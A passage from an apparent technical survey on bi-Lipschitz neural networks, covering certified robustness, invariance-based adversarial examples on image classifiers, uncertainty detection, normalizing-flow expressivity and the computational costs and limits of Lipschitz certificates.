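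*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by using a Lipschitz bound L on the score. A perturbation of length at most ε can raise the score by at most Lε. Including every label with a score of up to q + Lε therefore keeps the true label in the set at least as often as the threshold q did on unperturbed inputs. With q = 0.6, L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the new threshold is 0.74.

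The guarantee requires a larger prediction set, and a loose L can make the set too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues report that 1-Lipschitz networks give smaller sets than earlier robust methods on medium and large problems, including ImageNet, with almost no more computation than ordinary conformal prediction.

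## What does the inverse-Lipschitz bound add against an adversary?

The certified radius follows from ν alone and protects against small changes that alter the prediction. An adversary can also change what an image shows without changing the prediction. An inverse-Lipschitz bound does not prevent this, because it keeps the features of clearly different inputs apart but the head can ignore the features that differ. The bound does help to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and it limits the error when a network runs backwards.

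### Same scores, different image

A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a small input change that changes the prediction but not the true class, whereas an invariance-based one changes the true class but not the prediction. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the invariance-based type in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and pointed out that one input can be both. For example, if a network labels a picture of a cat "dog", the picture is a sensitivity-based example relative to a similar cat picture that the network labels correctly, and an invariance-based example relative to a dog picture with the same prediction.

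To see what a classifier ignores, they built one from coupling layers with as many outputs as inputs. A few outputs serve as class scores, and the rest aren't used for classification. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, close to the error rates of the standard VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

Their attack combines the class scores of one image with the ignored outputs of another and runs the network backwards once on the combination. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet has no inverse, so they used 3,000 gradient steps per image to match the scores approximately, and could again change the content almost arbitrarily. They ran no labelling study, so the evidence that the class had changed is how the images look.

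They also trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in 100 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The network used only additive coupling layers and no batch normalisation, so its global μ is positive, although they did not compute it. A positive μ therefore does not prevent this attack.

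On MNIST, the ignored outputs contained all the information needed to recognise the digit. A separate classifier trained on them alone had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

### The head's blind directions

The same problem affects any invertible network G followed by a linear head with fewer outputs than inputs. Let A be the head's weight matrix. For CIFAR-10 it turns 3,072 features into 10 scores, so the vectors v with Av = 0 fill a space of at least 3,062 dimensions. For any such v, the input

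x′ = G⁻¹(G(x) + v)

has exactly the same scores as x. Its distance from x is at least ‖v‖/ν and at most ‖v‖/μ. With ν = 4 and a v of length 20, x′ is at least 5 away. Since v can be arbitrarily long, so can the distance.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the linear case in terms of singular values. A matrix's sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, and its invariance depends on the smallest and on the directions the matrix sends to zero. Sensitivity and invariance can vary independently, so controlling one does not control the other.

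Their example uses spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on test data is nearly perfect because those coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared length. An attacker can move a typical inner point to the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's output, by a step of about 0.7 in the 10 ignored coordinates. The features here are the input itself, so μ = ν = 1, but even this lowest possible distortion does not help when the final decision ignores some of the features.

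A large μ can even make an attack more precise. The following argument uses only the definitions. Suppose the attacker wants an input that looks like a target image t but has the scores of x. Split the feature difference G(t) − G(x) into a part v that the head ignores and a perpendicular part of length ρ that it uses. The input x′ = G⁻¹(G(x) + v) has the scores of x, and its features are ρ away from those of t. Because G⁻¹ stretches distances by at most 1/μ,

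‖x′ − t‖ ≤ ρ/μ.

If the head's rows are perpendicular and have length 1, ρ is the length of the difference between the two score vectors. With ρ = 1 and μ = 0.5, x′ is at most 2 away from t, and doubling μ would halve that limit. For comparison, two CIFAR-10 images can be up to 55 apart.

### Checking where a trained network merges inputs

In a bi-Lipschitz network, only the head can merge different inputs. An ordinary ReLU network can also merge them in its hidden layers. Cui and colleagues developed a way to find out where this happens after training. For a chosen region, their program solves

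maximise ‖x − y‖ subject to f(x) = f(y), with x and y in the region.

If the maximum is zero, no two inputs in the region share an output. Otherwise, the solution is two different inputs with the same output. The program is mixed-integer because it represents each ReLU by linear inequalities and a variable t that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Standard solvers can solve it exactly. Repeating the check for larger and smaller regions gives the largest radius r around a point within which f is one-to-one. A related check finds the distance R from the central point to the nearest other input with the same output.

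For f(x) = |x| and the central point 1, r is 1, because a larger interval would contain points on both sides of zero. R is 2, because −1 has the same output as 1.

Cui and colleagues tested small networks that predict how a physical system changes over a short time. One network, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, modelled an oscillator and was trained on data between −3 and 3 in each of two coordinates. The check proved that this network is one-to-one up to 3.08 from the origin in each coordinate, which just covers the training region. For a model of a chemical reaction, the check found nearby states that the network maps to the same output. With shorter time steps, such states were farther from the states of interest.

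The result is exact, but it gives no value for μ, so the outputs of two different inputs could still be extremely close. The program also needs two binary variables for every input and neuron, which comes to 132 for the oscillator network. A CIFAR-10 network would need 6,144 for the pixel values alone. Cui and colleagues left larger networks and classifiers to future work. The layers of BiLipNet, published the following year, don't need the check because they are one-to-one by construction.

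If a classifier has fewer scores than input dimensions, a check for different inputs with the same scores would find some in any region, however small. A useful check would determine whether any such pair has different true classes, but a program can't do that without already knowing the true classes.

### True classes inside certified balls

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change, so a weak form of the attack always exists if the classifier makes any errors. Given a picture of an 8, the attacker can replace it with a picture of another digit that the network mistakes for an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore asked whether the true class can change within the limits used to test robustness.

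The experiment used MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the digit to look more like that image. One version limited the change to each pixel, and another minimised the number of changed pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

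| Change | Success rate, automated | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 of 784 pixels, by any amount | 55% | not reported |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, so ordinary ambiguity does not explain these rates.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, it predicted the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the examples made by hand, it agreed with the labellers on 12%. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the certificate guarantees a constant prediction in a region where the right answer changes.

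Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the successful automated examples with changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network matched the new human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. These figures cover only the 21 of 100 examples that reached 70% agreement. However, the trend was consistent across networks trained at different limits, and training at 0.2 already increased vulnerability to changes of 0.3 or more.

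An inverse-Lipschitz bound cannot fix such a certificate. If the certified radius around x is larger than the distance to the nearest input of another true class, the network is wrong at that input, whatever its μ. As the previous section showed, a positive μ forces the prediction to change somewhere within d/μ of x, where d is the distance from the features of x to the nearest class boundary. But the prediction may change in a different direction from the true class.

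Choosing a smaller radius avoids the contradiction but leaves other errors. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. A network whose output is constant over this distance still labels the pineapple a goldfinch, and one certified only over a much smaller distance may misclassify the noisy goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as the classification task, because one could then classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

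The Lipschitz certificates in the previous section are probably too small to contain many such changes of class. Their largest radius for CIFAR-10 was 108/255, or about 0.42. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per pixel value can mislead human labellers on CIFAR-10. Such a change has a Euclidean length of up to 5.4, about 13 times that radius. Shorter changes of class may exist, but the conflict would mainly affect certificates much larger than today's.

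### Training against excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the class but not for using all the evidence. In one test, they added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that encoded the class, and left the pixel out of the test digits. An invertible network trained with cross-entropy made no training errors but misclassified 57.1% of the test digits.

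Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the ignored outputs, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. An invertible network cannot discard information, so any class information removed from the ignored outputs has to move into the scores. Another loss term encourages the scores and the ignored outputs to be independent.

With this objective, the error in the missing-pixel test fell to 34.7%. In a similar test with misleading background textures, it fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 points compares the new network with an ordinary ResNet, so part of it comes from the architecture. On normal MNIST, the error stayed at about 0.4%, and changing the ignored outputs now altered a digit's style but not its identity.

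The ignored outputs still contained a good deal of information about the class. A classifier trained on them had an error of 27.7%, far above the earlier 0.34% but far below the 90% expected from guessing. The paper's theorem assumes that the ignored outputs contain no information about the class, so it does not apply to this network.

A certified μ could strengthen this approach. Without one, the network could shrink class differences in the ignored outputs until the second classifier can no longer detect them. With one, if two inputs are D apart and their ignored outputs differ by at most η, then by Pythagoras their scores differ by at least √(μ²D² − η²), provided μD > η. For μ = 0.5, D = 4 and η = 1, this is 1.73. The scores therefore cannot be identical, though the top class could still be the same for both inputs. The 2018 experiments did not use a certified μ in this way.

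Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation instead. They argue that robust training can make networks rely on simple features that predict the class in a tidy dataset but not in general. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after large perturbations. Rotating and shifting the training digits makes these features less useful. The resulting networks agreed with human labellers more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network.

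### Attacking the features of an i-ResNet

*Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) used invertibility to study sensitivity-based attacks. It replaced the non-invertible final layers of an i-ResNet with leaky ReLUs and reflections to make the whole classifier invertible. The modified network reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% for the original.

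They first attacked the network with three standard methods. Then they combined the attacked image's scores with the original image's other outputs, which don't affect the prediction, and inverted the result. They also tried the reverse combination. Neither gave a natural-looking image. The attacks had changed the scores and the other outputs together.

They also designed two attacks on the features, meaning the outputs of the residual blocks. The first sets the scores so that the runner-up class just wins, adjusts the ignored outputs to keep the features close to those of the original input, and runs the network backwards. The second adjusts all the outputs together. The table compares both attacks with PGD, a standard gradient attack, and the slower Carlini–Wagner attack.

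| Attack | Input change | Feature change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.52 | 23.9 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.085 | 1.90 | 44.7 |
| Feature attack, scores set first | 9.57 | 0.059 | 0.078 |
| Feature attack, all outputs adjusted | 3.23 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

Bai and colleagues reasoned that a small feature change must come from a small input change because the inverse has a Lipschitz bound, but their results show that the bound was weak. The Carlini–Wagner attack found input changes that the network stretches by a factor of about 22, and the first feature attack found changes that it shrinks to 0.006 of their size. If the columns are averages on a common scale, the true distortion is at least 3,600. The feature attacks were fast, but some of the images they produced looked very different from the originals. With a larger μ, the same small feature changes would have required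 much smaller input changes, and the attack would have been harder to see.

They suggested that defenders might detect attacks by looking for unusual patterns in the ignored outputs. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the features less than a tenth as much as PGD did, so a detector tuned to PGD could miss it.

### Distance-aware uncertainty

A network can also use its features to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. This is the idea behind SNGP, the Gaussian-process model from the earlier image comparison. If an input x is at least D away from every training input, then for every training input xᵢ

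‖G(x) − G(xᵢ)‖ ≥ μ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ μD.

So the features of x are at least μD away from the features of every training input. This rules out feature collapse, where unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones.

The amount of uncertainty this guarantees depends on μ. For example, a Gaussian process might have one noiseless training point and a correlation of e^(−h²/2) between points at feature distance h. Its variance at feature distance h from the training point is then 1 − e^(−h²), on a scale from 0 to 1. For an input at distance 10 from the training point in input space, μ = 0.2 guarantees a feature distance of at least 2 and a variance of at least 0.98. With μ = 0.01, the guaranteed minimums are only 0.1 for the feature distance and about 0.01 for the variance.

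In the two-moons test, the earlier experiment with interlocking crescents, successful detection depended on how well the network could shape its features within the certified bounds, as well as on the bounds themselves. At the lowest distortion, SNGP failed and BiLipNet succeeded, although both had a certified μ of 0.73. As the permitted distortion grew, BiLipNet's region of low uncertainty followed the crescents more closely, while SNGP's hardly changed.

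In their main image experiments, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, not the detection of unfamiliar images. Calibration on corrupted images partly indicates whether a model's confidence falls when its predictions become less reliable, and the results were mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BiLipNet's expected calibration error was about 0.05, compared with 0.065 to 0.079 for SNGP. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.126 to 0.137, about twice SNGP's, so equal bounds did not make the uncertainty estimates equally reliable.

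Distance-aware uncertainty also depends on Euclidean distance between images, which does not measure how much their content differs. The goldfinch with noise and the pineapple are equally far from the original photograph, so the guarantee is the same for both.

### Why small perturbations escape

Suppose a detector flags any input whose features are more than T away from all training features, where T must be large enough to let most normal inputs through. It will then flag every input more than T/μ away from the training data. But a perturbation of length ε moves the features by at most νε. If a normal input's features are at distance t from the nearest training features, a perturbation of length ε cannot trigger the detector when t + νε ≤ T.

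For example, let μ = 0.5, ν = 2, T = 5 and t = 4. The detector must flag inputs more than 10 away from the training data, but it cannot flag any perturbation of this input shorter than 0.5. The previous section's example had the same bounds and features 0.85 from the class boundary, which gave a certified radius of 0.42. A perturbation of length 0.45 might therefore change the prediction, and this detector would not flag it.

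With a very small μ, the detector may not be guaranteed to flag any unfamiliar image. The three components of the BiLipNet image model at c = 0.35 have a combined μ of about 0.006. With T = 5, the detector is guaranteed to flag only inputs more than about 880 away, but no two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than 55 apart.

An upper bound gives a better way to detect small perturbations. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the class scores, and let q be the margin between an input's top two scores. If a perturbation of length at most ε changes the prediction, the original class must lose its whole margin and the new class must gain one. Since a score difference changes by at most √2 Lε,

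q(original) + q(perturbed) ≤ √2 Lε.

So the two margins cannot both be large. For L = 1 and ε = 72/255, they add up to at most 0.4. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of 0.2 or less therefore catches every successful attack of that size on a clean image it accepts. A margin of 0.2 gives a certified radius of only 36/255, so rejecting low-margin inputs doubles the protected distance. However, the detector also rejects clean images with small margins.

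*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* builds detectors on this inequality without using μ. Because ordinary networks have no useful global L, it estimates a local value from perturbed copies of the input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, its detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the size limit, and 62% to 82% of these also met the paper's condition for a certificate. But that condition involves the original clean image, which a deployed detector does not have, so the user cannot tell which rejections are certified. At ε = 0.5, one detector also wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images, though adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

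### Stable reconstruction

The inverse-Lipschitz bound is most directly useful when the output is a measurement and the user wants to recover the input. An output error of length e shifts the recovered input by at most e/μ. This is the limit given earlier for rounding errors, and it also covers sensor noise and an adversary's changes to the output.

*Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (Arndt, Dittmer and colleagues, 2023) studies this for linear inverse problems, such as recovering an image from blurred measurements. The measurement is z = Ax plus noise, where A is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, A shrinks x by a factor of 100, so exact inversion multiplies the noise in that direction by 100.

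They approximate A with a single i-ResNet layer whose residual part has a Lipschitz bound c below 1, and then invert the layer. At c = 0.9, μ is 0.1, so the inverse multiplies errors by at most 10. The layer can learn eigenvalues of 0.1 or more exactly. Along directions with a smaller eigenvalue λ, the best linear fit has slope 0.1 and passes through the correct output at the average training input m. Its inverse gives

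x = (z + (0.1 − λ)m)/0.1.

Let λ = 0.01 and m = 5, and suppose the true input is 6. The exact measurement is 0.06, and noise raises it to 0.08. Exact inversion of A gives 8, an error of 2. The layer's inverse gives (0.08 + 0.45)/0.1 = 5.3, an error of 0.7. Without noise, exact inversion would recover the true input, 6, while the layer would give 5.1. The bound makes the reconstruction more stable by pulling it towards the training average.

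The right value of c depends on the noise, but Arndt and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, noise has no effect on a layer trained to approximate A, because the noise averages to zero. The user therefore has to choose c by hand. The alternative is to train the inverse directly to recover clean inputs from noisy measurements. Arndt and colleagues show that this adapts the reconstruction to the data in a way that approximating A cannot.

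The same inverse bound holds under either kind of training. At c = 0.9, an adversary who changes the measurement by 0.02 can move the reconstruction by at most 0.2. This distance is measured from the network's reconstruction without the attack, which in the example is already 0.9 away from the true input.

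## What do the two bounds cost in accuracy, expressive power and computation?

Some functions violate given bounds μ and ν, so no network with those bounds can represent them. Others satisfy the bounds, but a particular architecture or proof method excludes them. Certified networks also take more computation to train and invert than ordinary ones.

### What a fixed distortion rules out

A (μ, ν)-Lipschitz map can stretch distances at most τ times as much in one place as in another. ReLU itself breaks this limit, because max(0, x) is flat for negative x and has slope 1 for positive x. Suppose F stays within e of max(0, x) everywhere between −1 and 1. From −1 to 0 the target does not change, so F changes by at most 2e. From 0 to 1 the target rises by 1, so F changes by at least 1 − 2e. Both intervals have length 1, so the second change is at most τ times the first:

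1 − 2e ≤ 2eτ, and therefore e ≥ 1/(2(1 + τ)).

At τ = 8, the smallest possible error is 1/18, or about 0.056. The layer y = x/9 + (7/9)max(0, x) + 1/18, whose slopes are 1/9 and 8/9, achieves this error. At τ = 99, the smallest possible error is 0.005.

Increasing τ does not help F approximate |x|. In one dimension, a continuous one-to-one function must always rise or always fall. If F always rises, F(0) is at least μ above F(−1), whereas |x| falls by 1 between these points, so the largest error is at least (1 + μ)/2. The same bound holds for a falling F, using the points 0 and 1. Even with μ close to zero, F's largest error is no smaller than that of a constant output of 0.5.

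An inverse-Lipschitz bound also prevents a network from reducing the number of dimensions. Luo and colleagues note that a matrix with orthonormal rows, but fewer rows than columns, sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it has no positive μ. Nonlinear layers have the same limitation because, by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map to a lower dimension gives the same output to some pair of opposite points on every sphere, however large. A bi-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 therefore needs at least 3,072 features at every stage, while an ordinary classifier can have fewer features in later layers.

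A bi-Lipschitz map of the whole space to itself also preserves topology, so it cannot split a connected region or remove a hole. Suppose one class fills a disc in the plane and another fills a ring around it. The image of the ring under any such map still surrounds the image of the disc, so no straight line can separate them and a linear head must misclassify some points. The same is true of concentric spheres in higher dimensions. The invertible network that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on two such spheres must therefore misclassify some points, even though its measured accuracy was 100%.

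Adding one dimension removes this obstacle. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, r), where r is the distance from the centre, has the bounds μ = 1 and ν = √2, and a plane at a suitable height separates the disc from the ring. But the map's outputs no longer fill the feature space, so μ no longer gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest change of prediction.

### Distributions that a flow cannot match

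These limits affect normalizing flows especially strongly because a flow has to turn the whole data distribution into a Gaussian. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) proved lower bounds on the resulting error, measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution assign to the same event.

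Suppose F is trained to map the data to a standard Gaussian. F sends a ball of radius R into a ball of radius νR, so the model can give the original ball at most the Gaussian probability of a ball of radius νR centred at the origin. For example, if 90% of one-dimensional data lie within 0.1 of some point and ν = 4, the model gives this interval a probability of at most 31%, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The total variation distance between the data and model distributions is then at least 0.9 − 0.31 = 0.59.

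The bound μ causes errors where data are sparse, because F cannot shrink an empty region enough. Suppose half the data lie below −2, half lie above 2, and μ = 0.5. If F maps 0 to 0, it maps the empty gap onto an interval that includes everything from −1 to 1. The Gaussian has 68% of its probability there, so the model puts at least 68% of its probability where there are no data. Shifting F so that one edge of the gap maps to 0 can reduce this to 48%, but the model then gives one half of the data only about 2% of the probability. No other shift does better, so the total variation distance between the model and the data is at least 0.48.

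The paper's corollary for two groups of data separated by a distance D overstates the error, because it places a ball of radius D in a gap that only has room for a radius of D/2. In the example, the corollary would imply an error of at least 0.95. But if the data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, restricted to values beyond ±2, the flow F(x) = x/2 has an error of only 0.68.

In high dimensions, ν becomes the more restrictive bound, because nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies about √n from its centre, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Every image with pixel values from 0 to 1 lies within 27.7 of a uniform mid-grey image, so F maps all of them into a ball of radius 27.7ν. At ν = 1.9, the ball holds less than 0.01% of the Gaussian's probability, and every such flow fails almost completely. At ν = 2.1, it holds nearly all of the probability, and this particular obstacle disappears.

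Changing the Gaussian's standard deviation to σ has the same effect as dividing both μ and ν by σ. This reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without changing τ. Vérine and colleagues suggest replacing the Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, which can leave gaps between its components. They say such models are hard to train and that there is no efficient way to choose the number of components.

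These errors come from fixing the constants in advance. Schönlieb and Iske (2026), in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows*, proved that bi-Lipschitz maps can turn a Gaussian into an approximation of any probability density, to any accuracy, if μ and ν may depend on that accuracy. In the example with the gap, μ must be about 0.006 or less to reduce the total variation distance to 0.01.

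Their proof uses the mathematics of diffusion models. It replaces the target with a slightly blurred version that has no empty gaps, then gradually adds noise until the distribution is almost Gaussian. Moving individual points according to a differential equation changes their distribution in the same way. A point x moves with velocity −½(x + s(x)), where the score s is the gradient of the log of the current density. If the score has a Lipschitz bound M up to time T, the velocity has a Lipschitz bound of (1 + M)/2. The distance between two moving points can then grow or shrink by at most a factor of e^((1 + M)T/2), which gives finite values for both ν and 1/μ.

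A more accurate approximation needs less blurring and a longer time, which weakens the guaranteed bounds. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, so a given architecture may be unable to represent it, and training may not find it.

### Limits of architectures and certificates

The function −x preserves all distances, so it satisfies even the strictest bounds. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, citing earlier work, say that an i-ResNet cannot represent it. This is true in any odd number of dimensions. In one dimension, for example, every i-ResNet layer is an increasing function. But in the plane, −x is a rotation by 180 degrees, which nine i-ResNet layers can represent by rotating 20 degrees each. The residual part of each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 0.35. Multiplying the layers' certified bounds gives a distortion of about 680, although the true distortion is 1.

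A BiLipNet can rotate its input by 180 degrees without loosening its certified bounds, by using two orthogonal layers that each rotate by 90 degrees. One layer is not enough because, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network cannot rotate its input by 60 degrees, because its output is the gradient of a convex function and its Jacobian is therefore symmetric wherever it exists.

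A loose certificate can exclude functions too. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also cite a proof that ReLU networks with spectral normalisation cannot represent |x| when their certified bound is 1, even though the true Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Changing the activation to MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values, fixes this. With weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 both before and after the activation, the network computes |x| exactly, and both weight matrices have norm 1.

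When a trained network fits badly, comparing it with another design at the same certified bounds can help identify the cause. If the other network fits the same data well, the bounds do not rule out a good fit, so the cause must be the first network's architecture, certificate or training.

### Distortion and test error on the Rosenbrock function

Wang and colleagues made such a comparison by fitting the 20-dimensional Rosenbrock function with PLNets, f(x) = ½‖G(x)‖² + c with a bi-Lipschitz G. The target is the average, over the 19 pairs of neighbouring coordinates, of

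r(x, y) = (x − 1)²/200 + (y − x²)²/2.

The training set had 10,000 points drawn at random, with every coordinate between −2 and 2, and the test set had 500,000 more. The BiLipNet had two monotone layers, each with 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and about 2.1 million parameters in total. The i-ResNets and i-DenseNets were of similar size and had depths from 2 to 10. A depth of 5 worked slightly better than the other depths.

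Only BiLipNet reached a small training error, which fell to about 10⁻⁸ while its distortion was still small. The bounds therefore cannot explain why the other networks failed at distortions where BiLipNet fitted the points.

BiLipNet's test error was lowest at τ = 5, and allowing more distortion increased it. The 10,000 training points cover the 20-dimensional region very sparsely, so a network with looser bounds can vary more between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the limit on distortion acts as a regulariser, a restriction that helps a model generalise beyond its training data.

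However, no PLNet with τ = 5 can match the Rosenbrock function exactly. At distance h from the minimum, the two bounds keep f(x) − c between μ²h²/2 and ν²h²/2. The Rosenbrock function curves about 3,600 times as strongly in one direction as in another at its minimum, so an exact fit needs a distortion of at least √3600, or about 60.

The training data contain little information about the function near its minimum. A random point in the region is typically about 6.8 away from the minimum, and the target's values at the training points range only from 0.475 to 6.532. So a low distortion can give the best average error over the region even though the model has the wrong shape near the minimum. With more data, or with points closer to the minimum, the best τ might be higher.

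Wang and colleagues also compared several models on the two-dimensional function. An unconstrained network had small errors but had false local minima along the valley. A convex network had a single minimum but fitted badly because it could not follow the valley's curve. BiLipNet followed the curve and had a single minimum.

They then added sine waves to the target, which gave it many local minima. A PLNet can have only one local minimum, so it has to smooth out the others. BiLipNet's errors were still similar in size to the unconstrained network's.

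### The tension with classification

A classifier's final layer can separate classes more easily if the features of each class form a tight cluster far from the other clusters. The two bounds limit how tight the clusters can be and how far apart. If two images of the same class are D apart, their features are at least μD apart. If two images of different classes are δ apart, their features are at most νδ apart. The ratio of the between-class feature distance to the within-class feature distance is therefore at most τδ/D. When D and δ are equal, a ratio of 20 requires τ ≥ 20.

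A linear head reduces this problem because it doesn't require tight clusters. The network can put most of the variation within a class into the many dimensions that don't affect the head's output. But these are the blind directions from the previous section, where μ gives no protection against invariance-based attacks.

A Gaussian process that measures distance across all features is affected by this variation. In the previous section's example, μ = 0.2 guaranteed high uncertainty for an input at distance 10 from the only training point. This holds even if both inputs belong to the same class. Their features are at least 2 apart, so their correlation is at most 0.14, and the training point provides little information about the new input. A larger μ makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but can require more training examples to cover each class.

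The earlier image comparison suggests that certified bounds can also reduce accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images at c = 0.35, SNGP with batch normalisation reached 92.3% accuracy, against 84.5% for BiLipNet. On corrupted images, BiLipNet was slightly ahead, at 72.6% against 70.4%. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the gap on clean images does not isolate the effect of the bounds.

### Parameters, training and inversion

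Wang and colleagues count (3L + 1)d² + Ld free parameters in a BiLipNet layer with L hidden layers of width d. A spectrally normalised network of comparable size has 2Ld². At L = 8, the leading terms are 25d² and 16d², and their ratio approaches 1.5 as L grows.

The extra parameters matter only during training. Afterwards, a program can compute the final weights once and discard the free parameters. This leaves about (2L − 1)d² numbers to store, because the same matrix, apart from scaling, carries the input to the hidden layers and their outputs onward. Because the network uses that matrix twice, a forward pass takes about (3L − 1)d² multiplications. At L = 8, that is about 1.4 times as many as the spectrally normalised network needs.

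The Cayley transform adds a matrix inversion for each hidden layer at every training step. Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, while one round of power iteration takes about 2d². At the width of 256 used for the Rosenbrock function, d³ is about 17 million, and multiplying the training batch of 200 points by one weight matrix takes about 13 million operations. The inversions therefore add substantially to the work without dominating it, but in wider layers or with smaller batches they can become the largest part of the computation.

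BiLipNet's convolutional layers also need more GPU memory than spectral normalisation does, because they apply the Cayley transform through Fourier transforms. Training the original SNGP already used about 95% of the memory on an Nvidia RTX 3090, so Wang and colleagues made SNGP narrower to train both models on one such card. Their image results therefore do not show how either design performs at full size.

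Inverting the network takes longer as τ grows, because BiLipNet's solver has to take smaller steps. The simpler i-ResNet iteration also works on these layers, and needs at most about 2.3τ rounds to cut the error a hundredfold.

Splitting the distortion across several layers makes inversion faster. One layer with τ = 50 needs up to 116 rounds of the simpler iteration. Two layers with a distortion of about 7.1 each have the same combined distortion but need only 17 rounds each. However, as explained earlier, a deeper stack may not be able to use its full certified range.

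## Which attacks and failures do the bounds not cover?

A Lipschitz certificate rules out any change of prediction within a stated Euclidean distance of an input, for one mathematical function evaluated in exact arithmetic. An attack can succeed without contradicting the certificate if it moves the input farther than that distance or exploits a part of the system that the function doesn't include. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can also make the certificate false.

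### Stable but wrong predictions

A certified prediction can be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports results for a classifier on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. Its predictions were certified on 82.9% of the test points, but both certified and correct on only 62.7%. The error rate among certified predictions was therefore 24.4%, only slightly lower than the 28.1% for all predictions. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the certified predictions were wrong, and on MNIST fewer than 0.4%.

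Brau and colleagues note that certifying a prediction as correct would require knowing the true class when the network makes it. The best substitute is to measure the accuracy of certified predictions on labelled data, which helps only if new inputs resemble those data. Even a correct prediction can become wrong within its certified radius if the true class changes there, as with the altered MNIST digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study.

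### Other ways of measuring a change

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. If each of n values changes by at most ε, the total length can reach √n ε. For a CIFAR image, with 3,072 values, a limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of 1.74. The radii in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 36/255 to 108/255, or 0.14 to 0.42. A certificate at the largest radius covers changes of up to 1.9/255 per value, and one at the smallest covers up to 0.65/255. Neither covers turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and has length √3, or 1.73.

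One can prove a bound directly for the largest change in any coordinate. For a linear map, the Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. Converting existing Euclidean bounds is easier but weakens them. If a map from n-dimensional space to itself has a Euclidean lower bound μ and upper bound ν, the converted bounds are μ/√n and √n ν, so its certified distortion grows by a factor of n. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees shows that the true distortion can grow this much. The rotation sends (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), which increases the largest coordinate by a factor of 1.41, and (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which reduces it to 0.71, so the distortion rises from 1 to 2. BiLipNet's orthogonal layers, which have no distortion in Euclidean distance, can therefore have a lot in this norm.

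Changes that people barely notice can have a large Euclidean length. Brightening every value of a CIFAR image by 0.1 has length 5.5. A 5 × 5 patch that changes each of its 75 values by 0.5 has length 4.3. If an image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel completely changes 32 pixels, which has length 9.8. Small shifts and rotations move many such edges at once.

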